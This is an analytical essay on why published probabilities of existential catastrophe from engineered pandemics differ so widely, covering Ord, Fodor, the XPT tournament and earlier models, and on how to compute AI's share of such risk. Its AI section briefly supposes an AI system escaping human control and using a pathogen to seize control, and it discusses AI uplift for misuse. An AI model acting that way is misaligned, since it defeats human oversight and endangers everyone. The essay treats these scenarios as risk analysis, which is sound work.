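# Published probabilities of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and AI's share of them

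## What these probabilities measure

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people have made or modified, whether it escapes from a laboratory or someone releases it on purpose. No engineered pandemic has ever threatened human survival. Since 2008, a few philosophers, biosecurity researchers and forecasters have published probabilities that one will, usually within the next hundred years or by 2100.

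Published estimates of this risk vary widely. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists several. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, from 2020, is near the top of the list at about 3 percent, or one in 30. James Fodor reviewed Ord's book the same year, and his estimate is near the bottom at 0.0002 percent, or one in 500,000. Both cover the period up to 2120, yet Ord's figure is more than 10,000 times Fodor's. Some gaps between estimates reflect disagreement about biology and what people are likely to do with it. Others appear only because authors measure different things, and it helps to account for those first.

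### Which outcome

An existential catastrophe is either extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or a collapse or lasting dystopia from which humanity never recovers its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a pandemic that kills most people and leaves the survivors living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. This is an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives, because it loses most of what its future might have held.

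A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but is not necessarily existential, and there is no agreed threshold for how large that share must be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

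In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The results show how much a probability depends on which outcome it measures. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the medians for engineered pathogens. The superforecasters put 0.8 percent on a catastrophe by 2100, in which at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and 0.01 percent on extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Quoting the 0.8 percent as a chance of extinction would overstate their estimate by a factor of 80.

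The ratio between the two probabilities also varies by group. The biorisk experts in the same tournament put catastrophe at 3 percent and extinction at 1 percent, a ratio of three. The groups therefore differed less than fourfold on the probability that a tenth of humanity would die, but a hundredfold on the probability that practically everyone would. They disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction.

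An estimate of existential catastrophe also requires a judgement about whether society would recover. Societies have recovered from plagues that killed as much as half their people, but no one has data on what follows a higher, worldwide toll. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) simply assumed that one in ten attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would eventually end in extinction. That is a guess about politics and food supply as much as about disease. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and the same is true of someone living just after a collapse.

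Tables of estimates can easily hide these differences. Williams's table lists existential catastrophe by 2120 alongside extinction by 2100 and a population fall of more than 95 percent by 2100, with a warning that the outcomes differ. Its tournament rows also add the risk from natural pathogens to the risk from engineered ones, so they show 1.01 and 0.012 percent instead of the 1 and 0.01 percent for engineered pathogens alone.

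### A number for something that has never happened

Most of these figures are point estimates, meaning single probabilities with no range around them. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish probabilities that are frequencies, such as the share of drivers who crashed last year, from probabilities that are degrees of belief, which a person holds for reasons and ought to revise as evidence comes in. There are no past human extinctions to count, so an extinction probability is nearly always a degree of belief. Of the sources on existential hazards that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 percent relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

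Estimates can differ widely even when researchers use the same model. Beard and colleagues describe two groups that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a laboratory accident in influenza research starting a global pandemic. Their estimates were more than seven orders of magnitude apart, a wider gap than the one between Ord's and Fodor's.

A good track record does not settle whose probability is right either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, while the second never states a probability below 1 percent. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores better. In practice, past performance cannot show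 whether someone who gives a rare disaster a 1 percent chance should have said one in a million.

The essay is about AI, and its other main objection, that there is no class of similar past events to reason from, is weaker for disease, because there have been past pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons programmes. They provide some evidence of how often a pathogen kills one person in a hundred, but very little of how often one kills everybody, and the argument about rare events applies in full to estimates of the latter.

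A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is one third if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, but it could be as low as one sixth or as high as two thirds. Someone who answers "one third" has told you nothing about the hidden sides, and with engineered pandemics most of the relevant facts are unknown. Two people can both publish 1 percent when one has weighed a good deal of evidence against the catastrophe and the other has almost none in either direction.

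The median of a group is another matter again. It is the middle answer, with half the group above it and half below, and it may be that no member could give a chain of reasoning that leads to it. Medians can also fail to fit together, as Beard and colleagues note. Take three people who each estimate the chance of a terrible engineered pandemic and then the chance that such a pandemic, if it comes, ends in extinction:

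| | Chance of the pandemic | Chance of extinction if it comes | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Person B | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Person C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1 percent, but the median is 0.1 percent when the three people are asked directly. Each person's answers are consistent, yet the group estimate differs by a factor of ten depending on the method.

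In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the median forecast beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation on questions that have since resolved. But forecasters' accuracy on those questions was not correlated with their beliefs about existential risk, so it gives no reason to favor the high estimates or the low ones. Averaging also cancels errors only when people err independently and in different directions. The 1 percent median for extinction comes from a survey that only seven biorisk experts completed.

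### From a year to a century

Some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p)^100. What remains is the risk over the century:

century risk = 1 − (1 − p)^100

In one of their models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past terrorism and past wars to an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million from bioterrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. The combined risk of 1.9 in a million a year comes to 1 − (1 − 0.0000019)^100 over a century, which is about 0.019 percent, or roughly one in 5,300. Multiplying the annual risk by a hundred gives almost the same result when the risk is this small, but it overstates larger risks. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to 63 percent over a century, not 100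 percent, because each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. By the same formula, a risk of one in thirty per century is equivalent to about 0.034 percent a year.

All of this assumes that the annual risk stays the same for a hundred years, which is a strong assumption about biotechnology. If, for illustration, the risk starts at 1.9 in a million and doubles every ten years, the total for the century is about 1.9 percent. That is about a hundred times the total under constant risk, even though the risk in the first decade is the same. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that could put advanced weapons within many more people's reach. The end date also matters more if the risk grows. Counting from 2020 and stopping at 2100 instead of 2120 removes about a fifth of the total if the annual risk is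 constant, but about three quarters if it doubles every ten years.

The rate can also fall. Several XPT teams calculated that outbreaks killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years had historically occurred at a rate of about 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which would imply a 20 to 24 percent chance of one by 2100. But for non-engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 3.63 percent and the biorisk experts' was 8.14 percent. Most forecasters had lowered the historical rate, most often citing better medicine and other technology for responding to outbreaks.

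Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together is probably below one in 87,000, or about 0.1 percent a century. No such record covers engineered pathogens, and there is a biological reason to expect them to be worse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain that natural diseases often face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how well they spread, so evolution tends to work against pathogens that are as lethal as possible. No known disease combines the worst levels of contagion, lethality and resistance to treatment, though each of these exists somewhere. A person who set out to combine them would not be under evolution's constraints. They would still have to reach remote populations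 and get past rare genetic resistance and every countermeasure, and 80,000 Hours notes that many past weapons programmes ran into practical obstacles well short of that. The concern is mostly about the most extreme outcomes. The XPT superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity (1 percent against 0.8 percent), but they thought an engineered one over five times as likely to cause extinction.

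### Where AI comes in

AI can be involved in a biological catastrophe in three ways. The simplest is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause the catastrophe. How much misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who found that AI models outperformed most expert virologists on tests about complex laboratory protocols, and adds that those models are now several generations old. But the tests measure knowledge, which may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, since the old weapons programmes had plenty of knowledgeable people.

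An AI system could also cause the catastrophe itself through loss of control, in which the system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it. A pathogen is one weapon such a system could use, and 80,000 Hours expects it to require few resources compared with a nuclear missile. In the XPT, the biorisk experts gave much higher totals for extinction than the superforecasters did, yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and for attacks by states and other human groups. Williams offers one possible explanation, which is that some experts may have had an AI attacker in mind, a case the detailed questions did not cover.

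Finally, AI could speed up biotechnology in general, with nobody intending any harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the danger as science running ahead of human understanding and governance. The disaster might look like an ordinary laboratory accident, but involve an organism that no one could have made for another twenty years without AI. AI would then be a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. The same speed-up helps defenders, who already use AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the risk.

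Authors have their own rules for entering such cases under "AI" or "biology", but the size of AI's contribution is a separate question and has a simple formula. AI's share is the part of a biological risk that would disappear if AI gave no help:

AI's share = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI

If the risk over a century would be 0.4 percent without AI and is 1 percent with it, AI's share is 0.6 ÷ 1, or 60 percent. The same change can also be described as a 150 percent increase or as a risk two and a half times as large. AI's share is 50 percent if it doubles the risk and 80 percent if it multiplies the risk by five. The share reaches 100 percent only where there would be no risk without AI, as with attacks by an AI system acting on its own. It is negative where AI helps defenders more than attackers.

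AI's share of a risk does not show how large the risk is. Sixty percent of one in 30 is one in 50, while 60 percent of one in 500,000 is about one in 830,000. A share also applies to only one outcome. AI might greatly help a novice start a local epidemic but do almost nothing to help anyone cause extinction, or the reverse. And the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. If an attack could succeed only with both an AI system's advice and a careless DNA supplier, removing either would prevent it, so the whole of that risk could fairly be attributed to each.

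## The estimates published before 2020

Aird's (2020) public spreadsheet of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2020, lists nine for pandemics and biological weapons. Six of them predate 2020, and they come from three sources. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of a survey of people at a conference in Oxford. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote *Global Challenges* for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. The third source is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper. The three sources' estimates for engineered pathogens range from 2 percent down to about one in 625,000 per century, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Ord's and Fodor's estimates.

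Aird cautions that estimates like these are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people making them had seen one another's numbers. Pamlin and Armstrong list the 2008 survey among their sources, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it as one of their models. Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie all worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

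The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran from 17 to 20 July 2008. Participants, who were mainly academics with expertise in one catastrophic risk or another, filled in an informal survey that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each type of disaster they gave three probabilities, one for at least a million deaths, one for at least a billion, and one for human extinction. These are some of the medians:

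| | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All causes together | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but 40 times less likely to kill everyone. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a disaster that killed a billion people was to kill everyone. The result is about one in five for an engineered pandemic and one in a hundred for a natural one. For AI the two probabilities are the same, as if they expected any AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The participants didn't estimate these ratios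 directly, and ratios of medians can mislead, but the contrast is large.

The 2 percent estimate covers 92 years. If the annual risk is constant, it equals about 0.022 percent a year, or 2.2 percent over a century.

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results with a grain of salt, with good reason. They don't say how many people answered, or how many of those knew much about biology. They also left blank answers out of the medians, though they acknowledge that some blanks may have meant zero. This could have raised the medians considerably. For example, if a third of the participants left the extinction box blank and all of them meant zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the recorded answers.

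The survey report also mentions two biases, both of which would tend to push the answers up. Unpacking bias means that people give a higher total probability once someone has listed the separate ways a thing could happen. The availability heuristic means that people think something is likelier when examples come easily to mind, and several days of talks about global catastrophe would supply plenty of examples. The choice of respondents might also have pushed the answers up, since people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most.

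The categories overlap too. Someone who expected a war to end in a worldwide release of engineered pathogens could have counted it under both "all wars" and the engineered pandemic, so adding the 4 percent to the 2 percent would be wrong. But the pandemic question covered only the single biggest engineered pandemic, so an attack with several pathogens, none of which could kill everyone alone, might not count at all.

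### Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks

Pamlin and Armstrong tried to put twelve global risks on one scale. They estimated the chance of an "infinite impact", in which either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. This is close to existential catastrophe, but they treated most lasting dystopias as part of a separate risk, bad global governance, and gave no probability for it. They also estimated the chance of reaching an "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. For pandemics, they had in mind one that could kill 2 billion people or more.

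| Within 100 years | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |

Aird's spreadsheet lists Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates for synthetic biology and global pandemics as 0.0001 percent each. The pandemic figure is right, but the synthetic biology figure is a hundred times too low. Aird notes that he had not properly read the report, and he takes its definition of infinite impact from Beard and colleagues, so the error could have started with him or with them. Anyone relying on the spreadsheet would think that Pamlin and Armstrong gave natural and engineered pathogens the same probability.

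The correct figure, one in 10,000, also has little support. Pamlin and Armstrong describe their probabilities as an attempt to assemble existing estimates, and as placeholders for later work to improve. For synthetic biology they cite six publications, including the 2008 survey, but they don't explain how they got from those publications to 0.01 percent. The survey's figure was 200 times as high, even though it covered only extinction and theirs also includes collapse without recovery.

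Their view of survivors explains some of the difference. They consider direct extinction unlikely because they expect even a perfectly engineered pathogen to leave some people alive in isolated places. The danger in their account is that society becomes too small and fragmented to recover before something else destroys it. Most of the 0.01 percent is therefore a judgement about recovery, on which there is almost no evidence.

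Their two biological rows are also hard to reconcile. One in 100 synthetic biology disasters that reach the threshold becomes an infinite impact, compared with one in 50,000 natural pandemics that reach it. They explain the lower ratio by pointing out that a pandemic leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so survivors could rebuild. But the same is true of an engineered pathogen that infects only people. They give some reasons why the engineered case might be worse, such as an attacker modifying the pathogen repeatedly, or a pathogen that attacks a staple crop like rice. Those reasons may justify some difference, but they don't show why it should be a factor of 500. A crop disease also isn't a pandemic as other authors use the term, so part of the 0.01 percent may be for a different kind of disaster.

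They give only a range for AI, from zero to 10 percent. They say that the existing estimates came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for AI, and their sources are the 2008 survey and a blog post with its comments. The range is the same in both columns because they expected that an AI able to cause collapse could also kill the survivors. It tells us very little, since it allows for anything from no risk to a thousand times the risk from synthetic biology.

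### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether preventing extinction is a better use of money than preventing smaller biological disasters. To answer this, they estimated the probability of extinction in three ways. The first reused the 2 percent estimate from the 2008 survey, so it adds no new evidence.

Their second model is about research on pathogens that could start a pandemic. It has four steps:

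1. They began with an estimate that accidents in this research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a global pandemic.
2. They doubled it, on the grounds that deliberate misuse is about as large a risk as accidents.
3. They multiplied by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. This gives a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year.
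4. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe.

The result is between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year. Over a century, that is 0.00016 to 0.008 percent, or between one in 625,000 and one in 12,500.

This range covers only pandemics that come out of research, whether by accident or through misuse. Aird was unsure what it covered and guessed that it was for natural pandemics, perhaps with accidental releases included. He also lists the upper end as 8 in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times too high because that figure is the risk over a century.

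The fourth step matters most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that their figure of one in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary, and they regard it as very conservative. Using one in 100 instead would raise the top of the range to about 0.8 percent a century, not far below the survey's estimate, while using one in a million would lower it to 0.00008 percent. Data on laboratory accidents can't help choose between these values, because no laboratory accident has come anywhere near ending civilisation. The first step is also uncertain, because the two influenza accident estimates mentioned earlier are far apart.

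The third model starts from the observation that deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law. This is a pattern in which small events are common, large ones are rare, and the rate at which they get rarer stays the same at every scale. In its simplest form:

chance that an attack kills more than x people = x^(−a)

For attacks with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the exponent a to be about 0.5, which makes attacks about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. The chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), which is about 0.000014, or one in 71,000. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction. This gives an annual probability of extinction of 1.4 in a million.

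For war, they used data from 1820 to 1997, with an exponent of 0.41. This implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war begins roughly every two years, so the annual chance of one this deadly is about 0.00005. They assumed that a tenth of these wars would be fought with biological weapons and that a tenth of those would cause extinction, which gives 0.5 in a million a year. The two estimates add up to 1.9 in a million a year, or the 0.019 percent a century calculated earlier.

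The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent because it extrapolates so far beyond the data. If a is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the terrorism figure falls by a factor of about nine, and if a is 0.4 it rises by the same factor. The formula also puts no upper limit on deaths. With an exponent of 0.5, about four fifths of the attacks that "kill more than 5 billion" would kill more than 8 billion, which is roughly everyone alive. One could treat all of those attacks as extinction, which would make the figure of one tenth far too low, or assume that the pattern breaks down before that point, which could make the whole estimate far too high. Data on past attacks can't show which is right.

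### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad writes a blog series on risks that he thinks researchers have overstated. He examined these models in Part 12, and *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) summarises his conclusions. He correctly notes that many of the paper's estimates are orders of magnitude below the 1 to 3.3 percent that he finds among leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This gap matters for how people cite the paper. Toby Ord's estimate of one in thirty is about 175 times the power-law figure and more than 400 times the top of the laboratory range, and only the borrowed survey's estimate comes close to it.

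He also thinks that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support even for their low estimates. On laboratory research, he points to a thousand-page assessment that the US government commissioned in 2014. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1 percent of humanity, and it didn't mention existential risk. This isn't strong evidence that extinction is impossible, since the government wanted to weigh the risks and benefits of one kind of research and had no particular reason to look for the most extreme outcome. But it does mean that the estimate of one in 10,000 has no support from the people who studied these accidents most closely.

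Thorstad says that power-law estimates face substantial difficulties, and that even the most favourable published one is orders of magnitude below Ord's. The size of the extrapolation supports his criticism. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 22 people in several nerve gas attacks, and 5 billion deaths would be more than 200 million times as many. Gas also doesn't spread from person to person. A contagious pathogen might die out quickly or spread far more widely than chemical attacks would suggest, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

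The first of two main replies is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant their figures to be rough and low. They were arguing that prevention is worth paying for even on conservative assumptions, and that argument can work with inaccurate figures as long as they aren't too high. I find this only partly convincing as a defence of the one in 10,000 figure, because it is hard to know that a guess is conservative without some idea of the right answer.

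The second reply is that the models extrapolate from the past, but the worry is about what future technology will make possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie leave out the spread of advanced biotechnology to many more people. A reader commenting on Thorstad's post similarly argues that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. This is a good reason not to treat 0.019 percent as an upper limit, but it doesn't make the models more reliable. If the future will be so different, the past rate of terrorism is a poor guide to it, and a higher estimate has to come from an argument about what the technology will allow and who will use it.

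### AI in the early estimates

None of the three sources addresses how much AI adds to the biological risk. In the 2008 survey, AI and engineered pandemics are separate rows, and the AI row covers everyone killed by a superintelligent AI, whatever the weapon. If such an AI used a pathogen, a participant could reasonably have counted the deaths in both rows. The survey has no row for a person who causes a pandemic with an AI system's help. Some participants did want crash programmes in emerging technologies, including AI, partly so that people could use those technologies against other catastrophic risks.

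Pamlin and Armstrong come closest to addressing AI's share of the risk, in a chapter on how their twelve risks affect one another. They expect a safe AI to help against every other risk. They also describe how AI could make nanotechnology more dangerous, by designing weapons that need no central control, and how nanotechnology could give an AI more tools. They describe no such link between AI and synthetic biology, and remark only in general terms that AI would bring the risks of whatever technologies it made possible. They don't adjust any probability for this.

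Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory and power-law models have no term for AI. They rely on past wars, past attacks and estimates of accidents in existing research, so they are the nearest thing in this period to an estimate of the risk without AI. Snyder-Beattie has since given a personal estimate of 1 to 3 percent. The difference between this and the earlier figure of 0.019 percent can't be attributed to AI, because the earlier figure also leaves out cheaper and more widely available biotechnology, which could raise the risk even if AI gave no help, and because the two figures come from entirely different methods. A calculation that ignored these problems, taking 0.019 percent as the risk without AI and 1 percent as the risk with it, would put AI's share at about 98 percent.

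## Toby Ord's one in thirty

Ord's figure comes from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that he finished before Covid-19 appeared and published in March 2020. One in thirty is his probability that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. It belongs to a table of his best guesses, which includes these rows:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years | As a percentage |
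|---|---|---|
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is more than 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe, and he gives only AI a higher probability. An AI system that used a pathogen to seize control could arguably belong in two of these rows, so adding them together could count that scenario twice.

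Even careful readers misquote Ord's table. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, introduce it as a list of chances of human extinction, and Thorstad gives the period as ending in 2100. Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe and runs to about 2120. He dates a catastrophe to when it becomes irreversible, so a pandemic in 2115 that left a few thousand survivors with no way of ever rebuilding would count, even if the last of their descendants died centuries later.

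The figure also assumes that people will act to reduce the danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity mostly went on ignoring these risks, the total for the century would be about one in three. His estimate is one in six because he expects near misses and better arguments to make people take the risks more seriously. He gave no separate business-as-usual figure for pandemics. Doubling the one in thirty as well would give one in fifteen, but he may expect more improvement in some fields than in others.

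In the same interview, Ord said he didn't really think a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic could happen the following year, though either could well happen within a hundred years. Assuming a constant annual risk would therefore overstate the risk in the early years of his forecast and understate it in the later ones.

### The natural baseline

Ord starts with natural risks, using humanity's survival record of about 2,000 centuries, as in his 2019 paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall. If the risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million. At a risk of one in 10,000 per century, it would have been about 82 percent. So the true rate is probably much closer to one in 10,000 than to 1 percent.

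One worry about this reasoning is that our survival could just be luck, since nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. Ord answers in Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021) that species typically last about 10,000 centuries, which points to roughly the same rate without relying on our own species' survival.

Pandemics fit the argument less well than asteroids do, because people have changed how diseases arise and spread. *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios*, an edited extract from Ord's book, lists some changes that raise the risk and others that lower it. The population is a thousand times larger than it was for most of human history, farmers keep vast numbers of animals in unhealthy conditions, and travellers can carry an infection between continents quickly. But people now have sanitation, medicine and public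 health bodies, and some live in places as isolated as Antarctic research stations. Ord can't tell which set of changes matters more, and he calls this uncertainty bad news because it weakens a once-powerful argument that the risk was tiny.

Ord still thinks the natural risk is low. In a passage that Thorstad quotes from the book, he takes one in 2,000 per century as a ceiling supported by the fossil record. Modern conditions would have to make pandemics at least 20 times more dangerous to raise the risk to 1 percent, which he finds unlikely. He also expects most of the remaining risk to come from a permanent collapse of civilisation. The fossil record provides little evidence about that risk, since for nearly all of humanity's 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to collapse. His estimate of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics is therefore partly a judgement too, though it also rests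 on a calculation.

### Accidents, states and small groups

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are much worse than natural ones because someone may be trying to kill people and would not be bound by the evolutionary trade-offs that limit natural diseases. He described to Wiblin and colleagues a range of possible culprits, from scientists who mean no harm, through armies, to cults that want everyone dead. The culprits with worse intentions have fewer resources.

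The book discusses laboratory accidents at length, but they contribute little to its estimate. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory in 2007 through a badly maintained pipe, then escaped again two weeks after the laboratory's licence was renewed. Ord concludes that the escape of a pandemic pathogen from one of today's highest-security laboratories is only a matter of time. He gives no rate because laboratories don't publish good data on their accidents. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't think much of the one in thirty came from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. He said the resulting pathogens are somewhat worse than the wild strains, not thousands of times worse, and would still be very unlikely to kill everyone.

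States have far more resources. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Ord writes that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, but that there is no evidence that anyone deliberately tried to make a pathogen that threatened all of humanity. Ord worries that the logic of deterrence could push a superpower or a rogue state to try. He told Clearer Thinking that states generally wouldn't want to kill everyone, but that their weapons might do so anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four permanent staff in 2020, and the Soviet Union had broken it for years after signing. None of this comes with a probability. Ord does suggest that deaths from biological attacks may follow a power law, so the short historical record may not reveal the chance of an enormous death toll, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law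 model gave a risk of only 0.019 percent a century.

Ord guesses that small groups account for more of the risk over the century than states do, because of what he calls the democratisation of biotechnology. The first human genome took 13 years and $500 million to sequence, and 15 years later a laboratory could sequence one within an hour for under $1,000. The price of making DNA to order fell by a factor of 1,000 in two decades. Two of the field's biggest breakthroughs of the 2010s went from the world's leading experts to students in science competitions within about two years. Ord argues that as more people can use a technique, it becomes likelier that one of them wants to do terrible harm. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the nerve gas attacks, and says it sought the destruction of humanity. Thorstad disputes that this was its aim.

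Ord doesn't write this argument as a formula, but it has roughly this structure:

risk = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it starts a pandemic × chance that the pandemic is an existential catastrophe

The spread of technology raises the first term. If N people are capable of an attack and a fraction q of them would want to carry one out, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose q is one in a million. With 10,000 capable people the chance is about 1 percent, with a million it is 63 percent, and with 10 million it is practically certain. This is why Ord cares so much about the size of the pool, which he said in the 2020 interview could grow thousands or millions of times larger.

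Ord doesn't give a value for N or q, and a lot depends on what "capable" means. His evidence concerns people who can use a new technique. A student who can edit a gene is far from being able to make something that would end civilisation, and the number of people who could do that could be millions of times smaller. Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, including people with advanced training in biology, and it failed to make a weapon from anthrax. Ord can fairly reply that the cult was working in the 1990s and he is talking about a hundred years of progress. But he then needs to estimate how far the technology will get, and he says only that he sees no fundamental obstacle to further progress.

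The last term may matter even more. Even if an attempt were certain, Ord's one in thirty would require, for example, a one in three chance of starting a pandemic and a one in ten chance that this pandemic is existential. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that only one in 10,000 pandemics from research would be existential. At that rate, Ord's figure would require about 340 pandemics in a century. A pathogen designed to kill everyone ought to be much more dangerous than one that got out by accident, so their assumption doesn't apply directly. Still, a disagreement about this term could easily change the estimate more than everything Ord says about students and laboratories.

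A pandemic could be existential by causing extinction or permanent collapse, and Ord sees difficulties with both. To cause extinction, the pathogen would have to reach uncontacted tribes and the crews of nuclear submarines. A collapse would be permanent only if the survivors failed to rebuild, but he told Clearer Thinking that civilisation had arisen independently at least five times after the last ice age. He thought it very plausible that collapse contributed more to existential risk overall than extinction did, but he sympathised with people who found it hard to describe a collapse that was likely enough and also deep enough to be permanent.

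### The step to a number

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a short calculation for some of the other rows. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century at 5 percent, and the chance of such a war ending humanity's potential at 2 percent, which makes one in 1,000. For AI, he took a 50 percent chance that people develop something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which makes one in ten. These inputs are also judgements, but readers who disagree with a result can identify which input they dispute, such as whether they think nuclear war is more likely or more deadly than Ord does.

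Ord offered nothing similar for engineered pandemics. When Koehler asked why the figure was so much higher than the natural one, he cited intent and the growing pool of people. These are reasons to expect a higher risk, but they don't establish how much higher, and his answer would fit one in 300 about as well as one in thirty.

Secrecy accounts for some of this. Asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, Ord answered, "Quite a lot." He didn't want to publish a list of ways to make a pandemic worse, or explain how biology could kill everyone to people who say it never could. He also accepted that nobody should simply trust a person who claims to have heard frightening things, and he called this a real problem for the field. But a calculation as simple as the nuclear one would not help an attacker. For example, a 20 percent chance of an attack with a contagious engineered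 pathogen, and a one in six chance that such an attack causes an existential catastrophe, would give one in thirty.

So the step from the evidence to the number is a judgement, and Ord mostly presents it as one. He said he had tried to keep his subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, and he didn't expect the book to compel readers to accept the estimates. He published them because words like "serious" are so vague that one person might use them for a risk of one in a million and another for a risk of one in ten. This is a good reason to publish a number, but it gives others little reason to adopt it, and Thorstad and other sceptics have attacked the figure on those grounds.

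Koehler also asked whether someone with so little evidence should start from a low estimate and move away from it only slowly. Ord disagreed. He said a sceptical starting point can be useful in science, where it stops people from announcing false discoveries, but someone who wants an accurate belief should aim to be realistic rather than sceptical. Koehler worried that this would leave far too much to be afraid of, since people know least about dangers they haven't thought of. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough and that there has to be some positive argument for the danger. He was talking mainly about AI, and had in mind that humans' intelligence put them in charge of other species. For pandemics, the positive argument is that a growing number of people could cause one. That is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it is compatible with a very wide range of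 starting estimates.

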